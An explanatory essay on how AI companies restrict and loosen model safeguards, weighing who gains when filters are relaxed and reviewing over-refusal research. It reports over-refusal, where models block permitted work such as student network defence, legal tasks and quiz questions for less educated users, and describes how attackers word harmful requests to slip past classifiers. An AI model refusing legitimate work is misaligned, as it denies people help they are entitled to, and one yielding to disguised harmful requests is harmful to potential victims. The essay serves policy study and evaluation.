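# Who actually benefits when AI usage restrictions are loosened

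## What does it mean to loosen an AI system's restrictions?

Companies that offer AI models to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, restrict what people can do with them. These restrictions are meant to prevent misuse, such as hacking or weapons-making, but they also block a good deal of harmless work. So companies sometimes loosen them, which here means making any change that lets the service answer requests it used to block. Ordinary users and professionals should benefit, since the restrictions often hinder them by mistake. But people with harmful aims use the same services, and the skilled attackers among them may benefit disproportionately.

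Restrictions cause trouble when well-meaning and malicious users send the same request. For example, a user might paste in some code and ask for a list of its vulnerabilities, the flaws that would let an outsider take over the program or read its data. The code's owner needs the list to fix those flaws, but an attacker could use it to break in. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a similar example and concedes that restrictions have "historically created friction for good-faith work" because of this ambiguity. Knowledge or skill that serves both purposes is usually called dual-use, and it is common in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that the makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

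### What can stop the request

The first restriction is the written policy. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It forbids looking for vulnerabilities in a system without its owner's authorization, but allows research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. Whether the security review is allowed therefore depends on who owns the code, which the request doesn't reveal. The policy determines what the company may punish, but it doesn't itself block requests. Technical filters do that, and they follow the policy only loosely. Anthropic notes that a blocked request does not in itself mean the user has broken a rule.

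The next layer is the model's own training, in which the company teaches it to decline certain requests. Its refusals can depend on how a request is worded. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that began with a blunt "tell me how".

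Their remedy was to grade the answer instead of guessing at the intent behind the question. During training, each answer receives a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is their product. A clearly dangerous answer gets no reward however useful it is, and a safe but useless one gets little. This pushes the model towards partial answers, which for the security review might mean explaining a flaw and how to fix it without supplying a working attack. The method has not eliminated the problem. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test built from matched versions of the same task with benign, ambiguous or malicious intent, found models that looked safe on average but still changed their behaviour after a minor paraphrase.

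Developers training a model also have to decide how much risk to accept from users it cannot identify. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model to behave, advises Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to pick the best single response to all of them. Some tasks are dangerous enough to decline even if only one user in a million means harm, while others are fine even if most users do, because the possible harm is small. Anthropic adds that Claude need not act as the last line of defence, since there are other safeguards.

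The most important of those is the safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. It can mistakenly block a harmless request, which is called a false positive, or miss a dangerous one, which is called a false negative. A model that produces many false positives is said to over-refuse. In a post on the cyber classifiers of its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories, and small differences determine which category a security review falls into.

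| What the user wants | Category | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a simple or already known flaw | Benign | Allow |
| Find flaws that other available models could also find | Low-risk dual-use | Often allow, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Find flaws that other widely available models would miss | High-risk dual-use | Block |
| Turn a flaw into a working attack | High-risk dual-use | Block |
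| Write malware | Prohibited | Block |

The second and third rows are awkward because they differ in how well hidden the flaws are, which a developer who asks for a review usually doesn't know.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the company deliberately sets the classifier to block so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Fable 5 launched with a much wider margin than any earlier Claude model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards. A weak jailbreak may unblock only requests within the margin, which are of little use to an attacker.

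When a request is blocked, the service may pass it to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Claude reruns the request on the weaker model, shows a notice, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Opus 5 handles requests to scan source code for vulnerabilities, but a request to scan a compiled program, whose source the user may not have, can trigger a fallback. This distinction looks like a rough proxy for ownership, since people who have the source code are more likely to have written it. The classifiers that trigger fallbacks also read files, search results and stored memory, so something in pasted code could set one off even if the user's question is innocuous.

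OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system with two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on cybersecurity or biology, then a slower model trained to reason about the company's list of threats decides whether to block the answer. The system also restricts automated vulnerability research at scale for users without special clearance, so they may be able to review one program but not scan thousands.

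The last step is account review, which can happen well after the model has answered. OpenAI escalates accounts that cross a risk threshold to a deeper automated check and sometimes to a human reviewer. Repeated attempts to chain attacks together count against a user. The company may then add monitoring, suggest that the user apply for verified access, or suspend or ban the account. It may also switch the account to a stricter setting that refuses most dual-use cyber requests, so two people who send the same code and question can get different answers. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in a dual-use field.

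### Four ways to loosen

It helps to picture a classifier as placing requests along a line from plainly harmless to plainly dangerous, with a cut-off somewhere in between.

One way to block fewer requests is to make the classifier better at telling harmless ones from harmful ones. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it, and in the company's tests biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly get through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. A change like this should benefit everyday users most, because their requests are the easiest for a more accurate classifier to recognise as harmless. In principle it need not reduce safety. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model handles harmful requests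 more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones.

Moving the cut-off is a cruder way to loosen restrictions. The classifier ranks requests as before, but the company blocks fewer of them, which narrows the safety margin. Everyone whose requests fall between the old cut-off and the new one benefits. Many of them will be professionals, whose ordinary work is close to the boundary, but they also include any attacker who can word a request to fall within that range.

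Outsiders can't easily tell these two changes apart. Anthropic says its biology update both made the classifier more discerning and moved the boundary towards the dangerous end. The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show how much each change contributed or who sent the requests.

A company can also permit a category of request that it used to forbid. OpenAI once trained its models to refuse any prompt that came too close to seeking advice for wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues describe a newer rule based on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. A question about the tactics of car thieves now gets a broad overview of well-known methods. This probably helps a worried car owner or a novice thief more than an experienced thief, who already knows the methods. Permitting a category may favour unskilled offenders in particular, since they no longer need to trick the model into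 answering.

Finally, the company can keep the general rules and give only certain users more freedom, an arrangement known as trusted access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that, in OpenAI's tests, a model for vetted security specialists responded to 95% of advanced cyber requests, while the standard model responded to 1.5%. Trusted access favours professionals who can prove who they are, but also any attacker who manages to pass for one.

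### Who the users are

Everyday users run into AI restrictions by accident when they want help with a rash or a bug in their code. Professionals in sensitive fields, such as virologists and penetration testers (whom companies hire to attack their own systems), run into them constantly because their legitimate work looks like what the restrictions are meant to prevent.

Unskilled offenders have harmful aims but no particular expertise. Skilled attackers may know the harmful field itself, be good at getting past an AI system's safeguards, or both. People often confuse these two kinds of expertise, but Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks scores separately whether an output would help an expert hacker and how much skill with AI models it takes to obtain. An expert malware author may be bad at prompting, and someone good at jailbreaking may not know what to do with the result.

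What any of them gains depends on uplift, which is what a person can do with the AI that they couldn't do with the other tools available to them. Anthropic illustrates this with a software flaw called Log4Shell. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw.

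A company sees accounts and text, which don't directly show which group a user belongs to. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research.

### Why companies loosen, and why they hesitate

Much of the pressure to loosen restrictions comes from complaints. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes over 30 reports in April 2026 from people who said the filters on Anthropic's coding tool had flagged harmless work. These reports are evidence of irritation, but they are little evidence of how often the filters err. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had just joined Anthropic, made a similar complaint when Fable 5 came out in June 2026. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes him calling its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy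 for launch". An Anthropic spokesperson promised to reduce false positives as fast as possible.

Competition adds to this, because a developer whose security review keeps failing can take the code and the subscription to another company. OpenAI expects many models with strong hacking skills to become widely available, including some that anyone can download, and gives this as a reason to get its own models to defenders early. If attackers will have such tools anyway, a strict filter mostly hinders people who follow the rules. But this argument depends on how capable the alternatives are, so it is much weaker for a model that can do things no rival can.

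This is where companies hesitate most. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because its assessments suggested the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. OpenAI likewise warned in *Path to Astra* (2026), before the model's release, that its safeguards would cause more friction than the company ultimately wanted. Companies also face political risk. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic had to withdraw the model from all users for more than two weeks.

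No setting avoids the choice between refusing some harmless requests and fulfilling some harmful ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) acknowledges that no system can guarantee to prevent all cyber misuse without badly hurting defenders. The company also hears more about mistaken refusals, because people whose harmless requests fail complain within hours, while an attacker whose request succeeds has every reason to keep quiet.

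## What would count as attackers getting more than their share?

Whether attackers get more than their share depends on what one counts. Loosening a restriction can let through many requests from attackers while giving them little they couldn't have got elsewhere, or let through only a handful that do enormous damage. Skilled attackers benefit more than unskilled offenders by some reasonable measures and less by others.

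### Counting requests

The easiest thing to count is newly allowed requests, meaning those that a service blocked before a loosening and answers after it. Let p be the malicious fraction of all requests, from skilled and unskilled people alike. Let m be the fraction of malicious requests that the loosening newly allows, and b the fraction of harmless requests that it newly allows. The malicious share of the newly allowed requests is then

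pm / (pm + (1 − p)b)

The top of this fraction is the malicious requests let through, and the bottom is all requests let through. If m and b are equal, the share is p, so malicious requests are as common among the newly allowed requests as among requests in general. If m is larger than b, the share is larger than p, and attackers have got more than their share in the most literal sense. The rarity of attackers doesn't affect this test, though it greatly affects how many harmful requests get through.

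The odds that a newly allowed request is malicious are the odds for any request, p/(1 − p), multiplied by m/b. Statisticians call m/b a likelihood ratio, and it comes up whenever doctors move the cut-off on a medical test. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) gives an example using blood sugar and diabetes. Raising the cut-off from 93 to 98 milligrams per decilitre stops the test from flagging 21% of people with diabetes and 18% of healthy people. A reading between the two values is therefore only 1.17 times as common among people with diabetes as among healthy people, while a reading of 98 or more is 12 times as common.

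Similarly, loosening an AI filter slightly releases borderline requests, which may include a far higher share of innocent ones than the requests that stay blocked. To work out what attackers gain, a company therefore has to look at the requests the change would allow, rather than sample everything the old filter stopped.

### Where the filter started

Whether m exceeds b depends heavily on where the cut-off was before the company moved it. If the cut-off was sensibly placed, the requests just beyond it were suspicious enough to be worth blocking, and when attackers are rare, a request must look very suspicious to meet that standard. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) gives the condition for medical tests, which applies directly here. At the best cut-off, the likelihood ratio of a borderline request equals the overall odds against malice, multiplied by the loss from blocking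 a harmless request and divided by the loss from answering a malicious one.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious. If answering a malicious request is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the filter should block only requests that are at least 999 times as typical of attackers as of everyone else. If answering a malicious request is 100 times as bad, the figure falls to about 10. In both cases, loosening the filter slightly from the best cut-off would newly allow a much larger fraction of malicious requests than of harmless ones. By this measure, relaxing a well-placed filter normally gives attackers more than their share. That doesn't show the loosening was a mistake, since the company may have good reason to revise its estimate of the harm each error does.

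If the feared harm is so extreme that answering a malicious request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the same calculation gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.1. The company should then block even requests that are ten times as typical of harmless users as of attackers, which is the reasoning behind a wide safety margin. The block on almost all biology questions when Fable 5 launched looks like an example. If the company later decides that it was too fearful, or builds a classifier that can pick out the obviously innocent requests, it can release the outer part of the margin with m near zero. Attackers then get less than their share, because most of the newly allowed requests are questions about cholesterol results, which almost no attacker was asking.

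But m may not stay near zero. A company usually estimates it from old traffic, and attackers who notice the change can reword their requests to fit the newly opened band or move to the service from elsewhere. The formula is based on a fixed stream of requests, so it understates the attackers' share whenever they adapt faster than ordinary users.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. A service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Loosening the restrictions newly allows 20,000 of the harmless requests (b is about 2%) and 300 of the malicious ones (m is 30%). Malicious requests make up about 1.5% of the newly allowed requests (300 out of 20,300), which is about 15 times their 0.1% share of all requests.

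In this example, the loosening favours attackers 15 to 1, yet over 98% of the newly allowed requests are harmless because attackers are so rare, so critics and defenders of the loosening could each cite a true figure. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson described the same effect in 2000 for systems that detect network intrusions. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that most machine-learning detectors still raise a false alarm on roughly one harmless event in a hundred. A filter with that error rate would block 9,990 harmless requests here and at most 1,000 malicious ones. Nearly any loosening will therefore look benign if one counts only the harmless requests it frees.

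In this example, skilled attackers send half of the 300 malicious requests and unskilled offenders send the other half. For simplicity, we assume that every request gets its sender what they wanted. The skilled attackers would have succeeded by other means in 120 of their 150 cases, and the unskilled offenders in only 15 of theirs. We also assume that each success by a skilled attacker does 20 times as much harm as one by an unskilled offender.

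| | Skilled attackers | Unskilled offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Newly allowed requests | 150 | 150 |
| Would have succeeded anyway | 120 | 15 |
| Net gain in successes | 30 | 135 |
| Harm per success (units) | 20 | 1 |
| Added harm (units) | 600 | 135 |

Skilled attackers and unskilled offenders tie on number of requests. Unskilled offenders have a net gain from the loosening over four times as large, but skilled attackers account for 600 of the 735 added units of harm, or 82%.

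The last ranking reverses if a skilled success does less than 4.5 times the harm of an unskilled one. It also reverses if skilled attackers would have succeeded anyway in 144 of their 150 cases instead of 120, because their net gain is then only 6 successes and 120 units of harm. So the result depends on how good the attackers' alternatives are, which companies seldom measure. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models anyone can download, reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with the tools people already have.

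To judge whether skilled attackers do well compared with other offenders, one also needs to know how many of the original 1,000 malicious requests were theirs. If they sent 500, the loosening newly allowed 30% of their requests and 30% of the unskilled offenders', so neither group had an advantage. If they sent only 200, it newly allowed 75% of theirs and 19% of the unskilled offenders', a large advantage that isn't visible from the tie in the table's top row.

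Requests also differ in how much of an attack they carry out. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) grades this on a four-step scale. Scanning code for common vulnerabilities contributes minimally to an attack, writing a working attack for each flaw contributes meaningfully, and finding targets online and running the attack against them automates nearly everything. A count of newly allowed requests treats all of these alike, so it will be badly misleading if skilled attackers ask mostly for small pieces they can assemble themselves.

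### Do skilled attackers gain most or least?

The argument that attackers gain most is that they can disguise their requests. A filter classifies text, so someone who knows what ordinary security work looks like can write a request that resembles it. In an example from Linder and colleagues, two prompts asked for the same actions, including collecting login credentials from cloud storage and deleting the logs. Three leading models refused one prompt and complied with the other, although only the opening words differed. A modest loosening therefore helps a skilled attacker, who can word a request to fall within the newly permitted range, but does nothing for an unskilled offender who asks bluntly for malware, because that request is still far beyond the cut-off.

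*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) puts a similar idea in mathematical form, modelling a classifier that people can game by changing how they present themselves. One group can do this more easily than the other. If the cut-off is high enough to sort that group correctly, it will wrongly reject some deserving members of the other group. Lowering it enough to sort the other group correctly will let in some undeserving members of the group that games more easily. For an AI service, this suggests that a filter strict enough to stop people who are good at disguise will also block honest users who word their requests clumsily. Loosening the filter to help those users will also benefit some of the people who are good at disguise.

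This argument has a gap, because an attacker whose disguise already worked before the loosening gains nothing from it. The attackers who gain are those whose disguises used to fail or take a lot of work. For many skilled attackers, the only benefit may be time saved. Cutting the work of getting past a filter from a week to an hour could change what an attacker attempts, but cutting it from ten minutes to five probably wouldn't.

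Skilled attackers arguably gain least from a newly helpful AI service. They can already write the attack by hand, use another model or adapt existing tools, so the service mostly offers them convenience. Unskilled offenders can't do any of these things as well. Linder and colleagues use the technical complexity of an answer to estimate how much expertise an attacker would need to manage without the model. By that logic, a complex answer helps most when the attacker couldn't have produced it. A simple answer may be of little use to anyone, because a web search would supply it.

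This argument has a gap too. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes each person as starting with part of a ladder to harm already built. AI adds some rungs, and others may still be missing. Suppose a novice lacks eight rungs, an expert lacks one, and loosening the restrictions supplies up to three. The novice has learned much more than the expert but still can't do harm, whereas the expert now can. So the alternatives argument is probably right for harms with short ladders, such as simple scams, where AI can supply everything a novice lacks. It is much weaker for a biological weapon or an attack on a well-defended network, where only experts are close enough to the top for a few more rungs to matter.

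Skill at prompting and expertise in the harmful field also affect the gain differently. Someone who is good at prompting but knows little about hacking can disguise a request but lacks an expert's alternatives to the model. If the old filter really was stopping them, they might gain more than a complete novice or a professional. An expert in the harmful field who is bad at prompting might gain very little, because they have those alternatives and are less able to disguise their requests. Calling both people "skilled attackers" makes the argument about disguise and the argument about alternatives seem to conflict more than they do.

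The most detailed attempt to quantify this doesn't support a general rule in either direction. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, by attackers ranging from amateurs to top state agencies. For each, it estimates the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, first without AI and then with it. The increase in expected harm from the AI of October 2025 was largest for amateur phishing, but the pattern didn't continue as attackers' skill increased. For espionage by the most capable states, expected harm fell, because small decreases in several factors multiplied into a large one. The paper's explanation is that AI tools of the time could mislead such attackers or slow them down, although part of the drop came from the way the estimates were made.

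These results are weak evidence about loosening. Most of the estimates came from language models playing the part of experts, and in the one scenario that also included human experts, the nine humans predicted much larger increases. The comparison is also between AI and no AI, not between a strict filter and a looser one. Murray and colleagues call their figures illustrative, and expected harm rose a good deal when they assumed more capable models. Still, the work shows that a single multiplier, like the 20 in the invented example, can hide changes in several things at once.

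An experiment with both experts and novices would provide better evidence. Researchers could give them safe stand-ins for harmful tasks and randomly assign each participant the service as it was before or after the loosening. Everyone should be free to use search engines, other models and any other tools. A larger improvement in the experts' results would favour the disguise argument, while a larger improvement in the novices' results would favour the alternatives argument. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call for more safety research of this kind, with human participants, and less reliance on fixed tests of model outputs.

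Companies could also measure how hard their filters are to evade. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes a hypothetical developer who hires testers to get past its safeguards, estimates the effort they needed, and enters that estimate into a model of how much the AI helps attackers. Running the same test before and after a loosening would show whose effort fell. Account records would also help, particularly if they showed what attackers did after a refusal. If skilled attackers usually reworded the request and succeeded, or finished the job with another tool, the old filter had hardly hindered them, so they gained little from the loosening.

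### Weighing misuse against use

None of these shares is enough to decide whether loosening a restriction is worthwhile. A company could accept a change that greatly favours attackers if they would do only slightly more harm and everyone else would benefit a lot. It could also reject a change that gives attackers less than their share if a single successful attack would be catastrophic.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and break it into two ratios. The Value Ratio compares the total harm of the misuses with the total value of the legitimate uses. The Targetedness Ratio compares how strongly a restriction affects misuse with how strongly it affects use. Written out in full, their measure multiplies four things:

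- the number of misuses divided by the number of uses
- the average harm of a misuse divided by the average value of a use
- the percentage of misuses that the restriction catches divided by the percentage of uses that it catches by mistake
- the average effect on the misuses caught divided by the average effect on the uses caught

A higher result makes a stronger case for the restriction. The same calculation applies in reverse to a loosening, with m and b as the percentages that the filter stops catching. The likelihood ratio m/b is therefore only one of four terms, and the other three can easily outweigh it.

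In the invented example, the 300 newly allowed malicious requests lead to 3,150 units of harm, but 2,415 of those would have occurred anyway. The old filter was preventing only 735, or 23%. Divided among the 20,000 harmless requests, those 735 units mean that the loosening does more good than harm if an average harmless answer is worth more than about 3.7% of the damage from one unskilled success. The same discount should apply to the benefits, since many harmless users also have alternatives. If half of them would have found their answer elsewhere, the threshold rises to a little over 7%.

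Two of Anderljung and Hazell's cases show how the terms interact. A request for a spear-phishing email, a scam message tailored to its victim, looks much like a request for a marketing email, so a filter would obstruct a lot of ordinary business to stop a few scams. The other case is drug-design software. In 2021 two researchers reversed one setting in such a program so that it favoured toxic molecules. Running on an old laptop, it produced over 40,000 of them within hours and predicted that some would be deadlier than known nerve agents. Here the harm could be so severe, and defending people afterwards so difficult, that restrictions seem justified even if they inconvenience many chemists. Anderljung and Hazell suggest an approval process for researchers who need the dangerous outputs.

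They generally regard restrictions on what AI can do as a blunt tool, because spam filters, fraud controls and the police act later, when there is more information about what someone is doing. They favour restrictions where those later defences are too weak, the potential harm is large, or the restriction barely affects legitimate use.

The framework's main difficulty is that it relies on averages. If one misuse in a million does more damage than all the others together, the average depends almost entirely on a guess about that one case, which is much more likely to involve a skilled attacker. Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm, while the defensive value of AI is spread over many users.

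### Marginal risk and its critics

It has become standard in AI policy to assess marginal risk, which is the risk that remains after subtracting what attackers could have done anyway. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed the idea for models that anyone can download, to assess how much risk these models add to what existing technology and restricted models already pose. They first specify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. They then assess the existing risk and defences, look for evidence that the model adds to the risk, consider how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state what remains uncertain.

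When Kapoor and colleagues applied this to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated vulnerability detection in software, where attackers had long had good tools, and considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which had become far easier to make. The low rating was based on the open models of early 2024, so it is weak evidence about today's much stronger ones. As Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, the method also provides no way to weigh the added risk against the added benefits, so it can complement Anderljung and Hazell's approach but not replace it.

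For a loosening, the marginal risk is the net gain from the worked example, weighted by harm. It seems right to count only this, because harm that would have happened anyway isn't a reason to keep a filter. But it is hard to decide what "anyway" includes. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the same inconsistency.

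If five companies with similar models and filters all consider the loosening in the worked example, the first to go ahead adds 735 units of harm. Each of the other four can then argue that its own loosening adds nothing, since any attacker it turned away could go to the first company. Once all five have loosened, none of them can reduce the harm by reversing its decision alone, so each has a marginal risk of zero even though together they are responsible for all 735 units. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the case of a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine's owner could argue that its own dust made no difference, but some courts would hold all the owners liable.

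The example is simplified, but real policies make it possible. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to their competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allowed it to lower safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. The conditions included announcing the change and remaining more protective than the rival.

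Williams and colleagues also doubt that attackers move between services as freely as the argument assumes. Some won't know that a more permissive model exists, and some will find it too hard to use. Others may combine two models with different strengths and do more harm than either would allow alone. A company can therefore overstate what attackers would have achieved without its model, and so underestimate what loosening its restrictions gives them. The error is likely to be largest for unskilled offenders, who know least about the alternatives.

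Another worry is that if every decision uses the current market as its baseline, each increase in risk can look negligible while the total keeps growing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope for developers to compare new open models with their own previous ones. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues more bluntly that if ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total rises by 10%. It adds that "everyone else is doing it" is rarely a good excuse for endangering people's lives.

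Some of these problems have partial remedies. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, "a 10% increase in successful misuse" means little without knowing the kind of misuse and how much there was before. A company could also measure the effect of loosening its restrictions against two baselines, one fixed at a past date and one that includes current rivals. The fixed baseline would show gradual growth in the total, and the current one would show how much harm the company could still prevent by itself.

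Companies may also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to marginal risk. Anthropic tells Claude to consider whether information is freely available, and thinks it is probably fine to explain which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. But it wants Claude to hesitate when asked for detailed instructions for making dangerous gases at home, even if the user could find them elsewhere, because readily providing them would be out of character for Claude.

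## Who is refused by mistake?

Apart from attackers, the people who stand to gain from looser restrictions are those whose harmless requests the service now blocks. Research on these mistaken refusals mostly starts from lists of test questions, so it shows much more about which requests a service wrongly refuses than about who sends them.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was the first widely used list of harmless questions whose key words sound dangerous. It has 250 of them, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). It also has 200 unsafe questions, made by changing a few words in the harmless ones, so that a model can't do well by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 22%. It wouldn't explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, and it treated a question about buying a can of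 coke as a drug enquiry. GPT-4 fully refused only 6%, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters.

Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to react to words like "kill" instead of to whole sentences. The standing instructions that Meta supplied with Llama 2 caused some of the mistaken refusals. Without them, full refusals of harmless questions fell from 38% to 14%, and the model still fully answered none of the unsafe ones. Meta dropped the instructions after this and other criticism. This early loosening seems to have helped only harmless users, but the unsafe questions were short and blunt, so the test couldn't detect any benefit to someone who disguises a request.

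These questions were too easy for newer models. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used one AI model to write requests that looked harmful but weren't, and a second to judge whether they were really safe. It kept a request only if at least one model from a larger pool refused it. This produced 16,000 prompts on 44 topics, including about 1,100 that human annotators checked for use as a test. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each fully answered fewer than half of the test prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 answered 88%.

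These figures are useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often real users are refused. In the same paper, the same models refused 40% of the prompts in FalseReject, 12% in XSTest and 6% of the 80,000 in OR-Bench. Models will naturally refuse many prompts that someone selected because models refuse them.

### Students defending a network

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 real requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional hackers. The students all had permission to do this work, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake. The models, all from 2024, refused 291 requests overall, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download, 6.6%.

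The refusal rate depended heavily on the task and was highest for the work that most resembles an attacker's. The models refused 44% of the students' requests about system hardening (closing off weak points before anyone attacks them), 34% about analysing malware, 23% about assessing vulnerabilities, 19% about responding to an incident and none about analysing logs.

The models more often refused requests that contained alarming words. The researchers listed eleven such words, including "exploit", "payload" and "bypass", and found that the models refused 30.5% of requests containing at least one of them, compared with 11.2% of the rest.

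Saying that one was authorised also seemed to make refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition, the defending team or some other sign of permission, and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers had the first group rewritten without these signs, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to treat such claims as suspect because attackers often fake them.

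The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for requests with both an alarming word and a claim of permission. That rate is very uncertain because the published percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained an alarming word, and only about ten of those also claimed permission. They also imply that nearly nine in ten refusals involved none of the eleven words. Consistent with this, the paper found that a statistical model could predict refusals well from the overall meaning of a request, but barely better than chance from the listed words and claims of permission.

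The reported refusal rates are probably too high. The researchers detected refusals by searching the answers for set phrases, including "could be used for" and "potentially dangerous", but a helpful explanation of malware might contain either. In a sample that people also checked, the automatic method counted 50% of answers as refusals and the human annotators counted 35%. The error could well be largest for malware and vulnerabilities, where helpful answers are most likely to include warnings.

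Some refusals may also have been justified. One student asked Llama for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train "cyber athletes" for a competition try-out. The student was honest, but this is an attack tool, and a company that knew nothing about the try-out might reasonably decline to write it.

### Do refusals burden defenders more than attackers?

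Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals hinder defenders more than attackers, because attackers can use jailbreaks or unrestricted models while defenders have to put up with the refusals. This may be true, but their data can't show it, because the study estimates how often three models refused legitimate requests and has no matching figure for malicious ones. If the same models refused 60% of attackers' requests, they hindered attackers far more than defenders, but if they refused 6%, the complaint is justified. Giving the same models to the professional hackers on the other side of the competition would have provided at least a rough comparison.

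The argument also depends on who can switch to another tool. A skilled attacker probably can, but so can a student, and Llama refused a third as often as Claude. Campbell and colleagues reply that defenders work within organisations that limit their choice of software. That is plausible for a bank's security team but less so for a freelance developer.

The finding about permission best supports their view, though only indirectly. Honest people tend to explain themselves, while a skilled attacker who learns that explanations raise suspicion can leave them out. A model that penalises explanations therefore puts honest users at a disadvantage, but it may also catch some unskilled offenders who copy a false claim of permission from a jailbreak guide.

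### Does it matter who the user claims to be?

Lawyers can run into the same problem. Their ordinary documents describe violence and sexual offences, and confidentiality often leads them to use small models that run on their own computers. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on harmless prompts about sensitive topics, with and without an opening line such as "I am a defense lawyer". Adding the legal role significantly increased refusals in three of the four. In two of them, it caused more refusals than a line telling the model to ignore its usual restrictions. The researchers then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real Swiss criminal judgments, this time with an opening line that claimed to come from counsel at a national supreme court.

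Refusals can also vary with user traits other than profession. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Few people would call these questions dangerous, but Claude Opus refused far more of them when the biography described a less educated, non-native speaker of English.

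| Statement added | Task | Model | Refused without it | Refused with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme court counsel | English judgments | Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% | 69.0% |
| Supreme court counsel | English judgments | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Supreme court counsel | French judgments | Apertus 8B | 1.1% | 19.3% |
| Supreme court counsel | German judgments | Apertus 8B | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Less educated, non-native speaker | Quiz questions | Claude Opus (2024) | 3.6% | Almost 11% |
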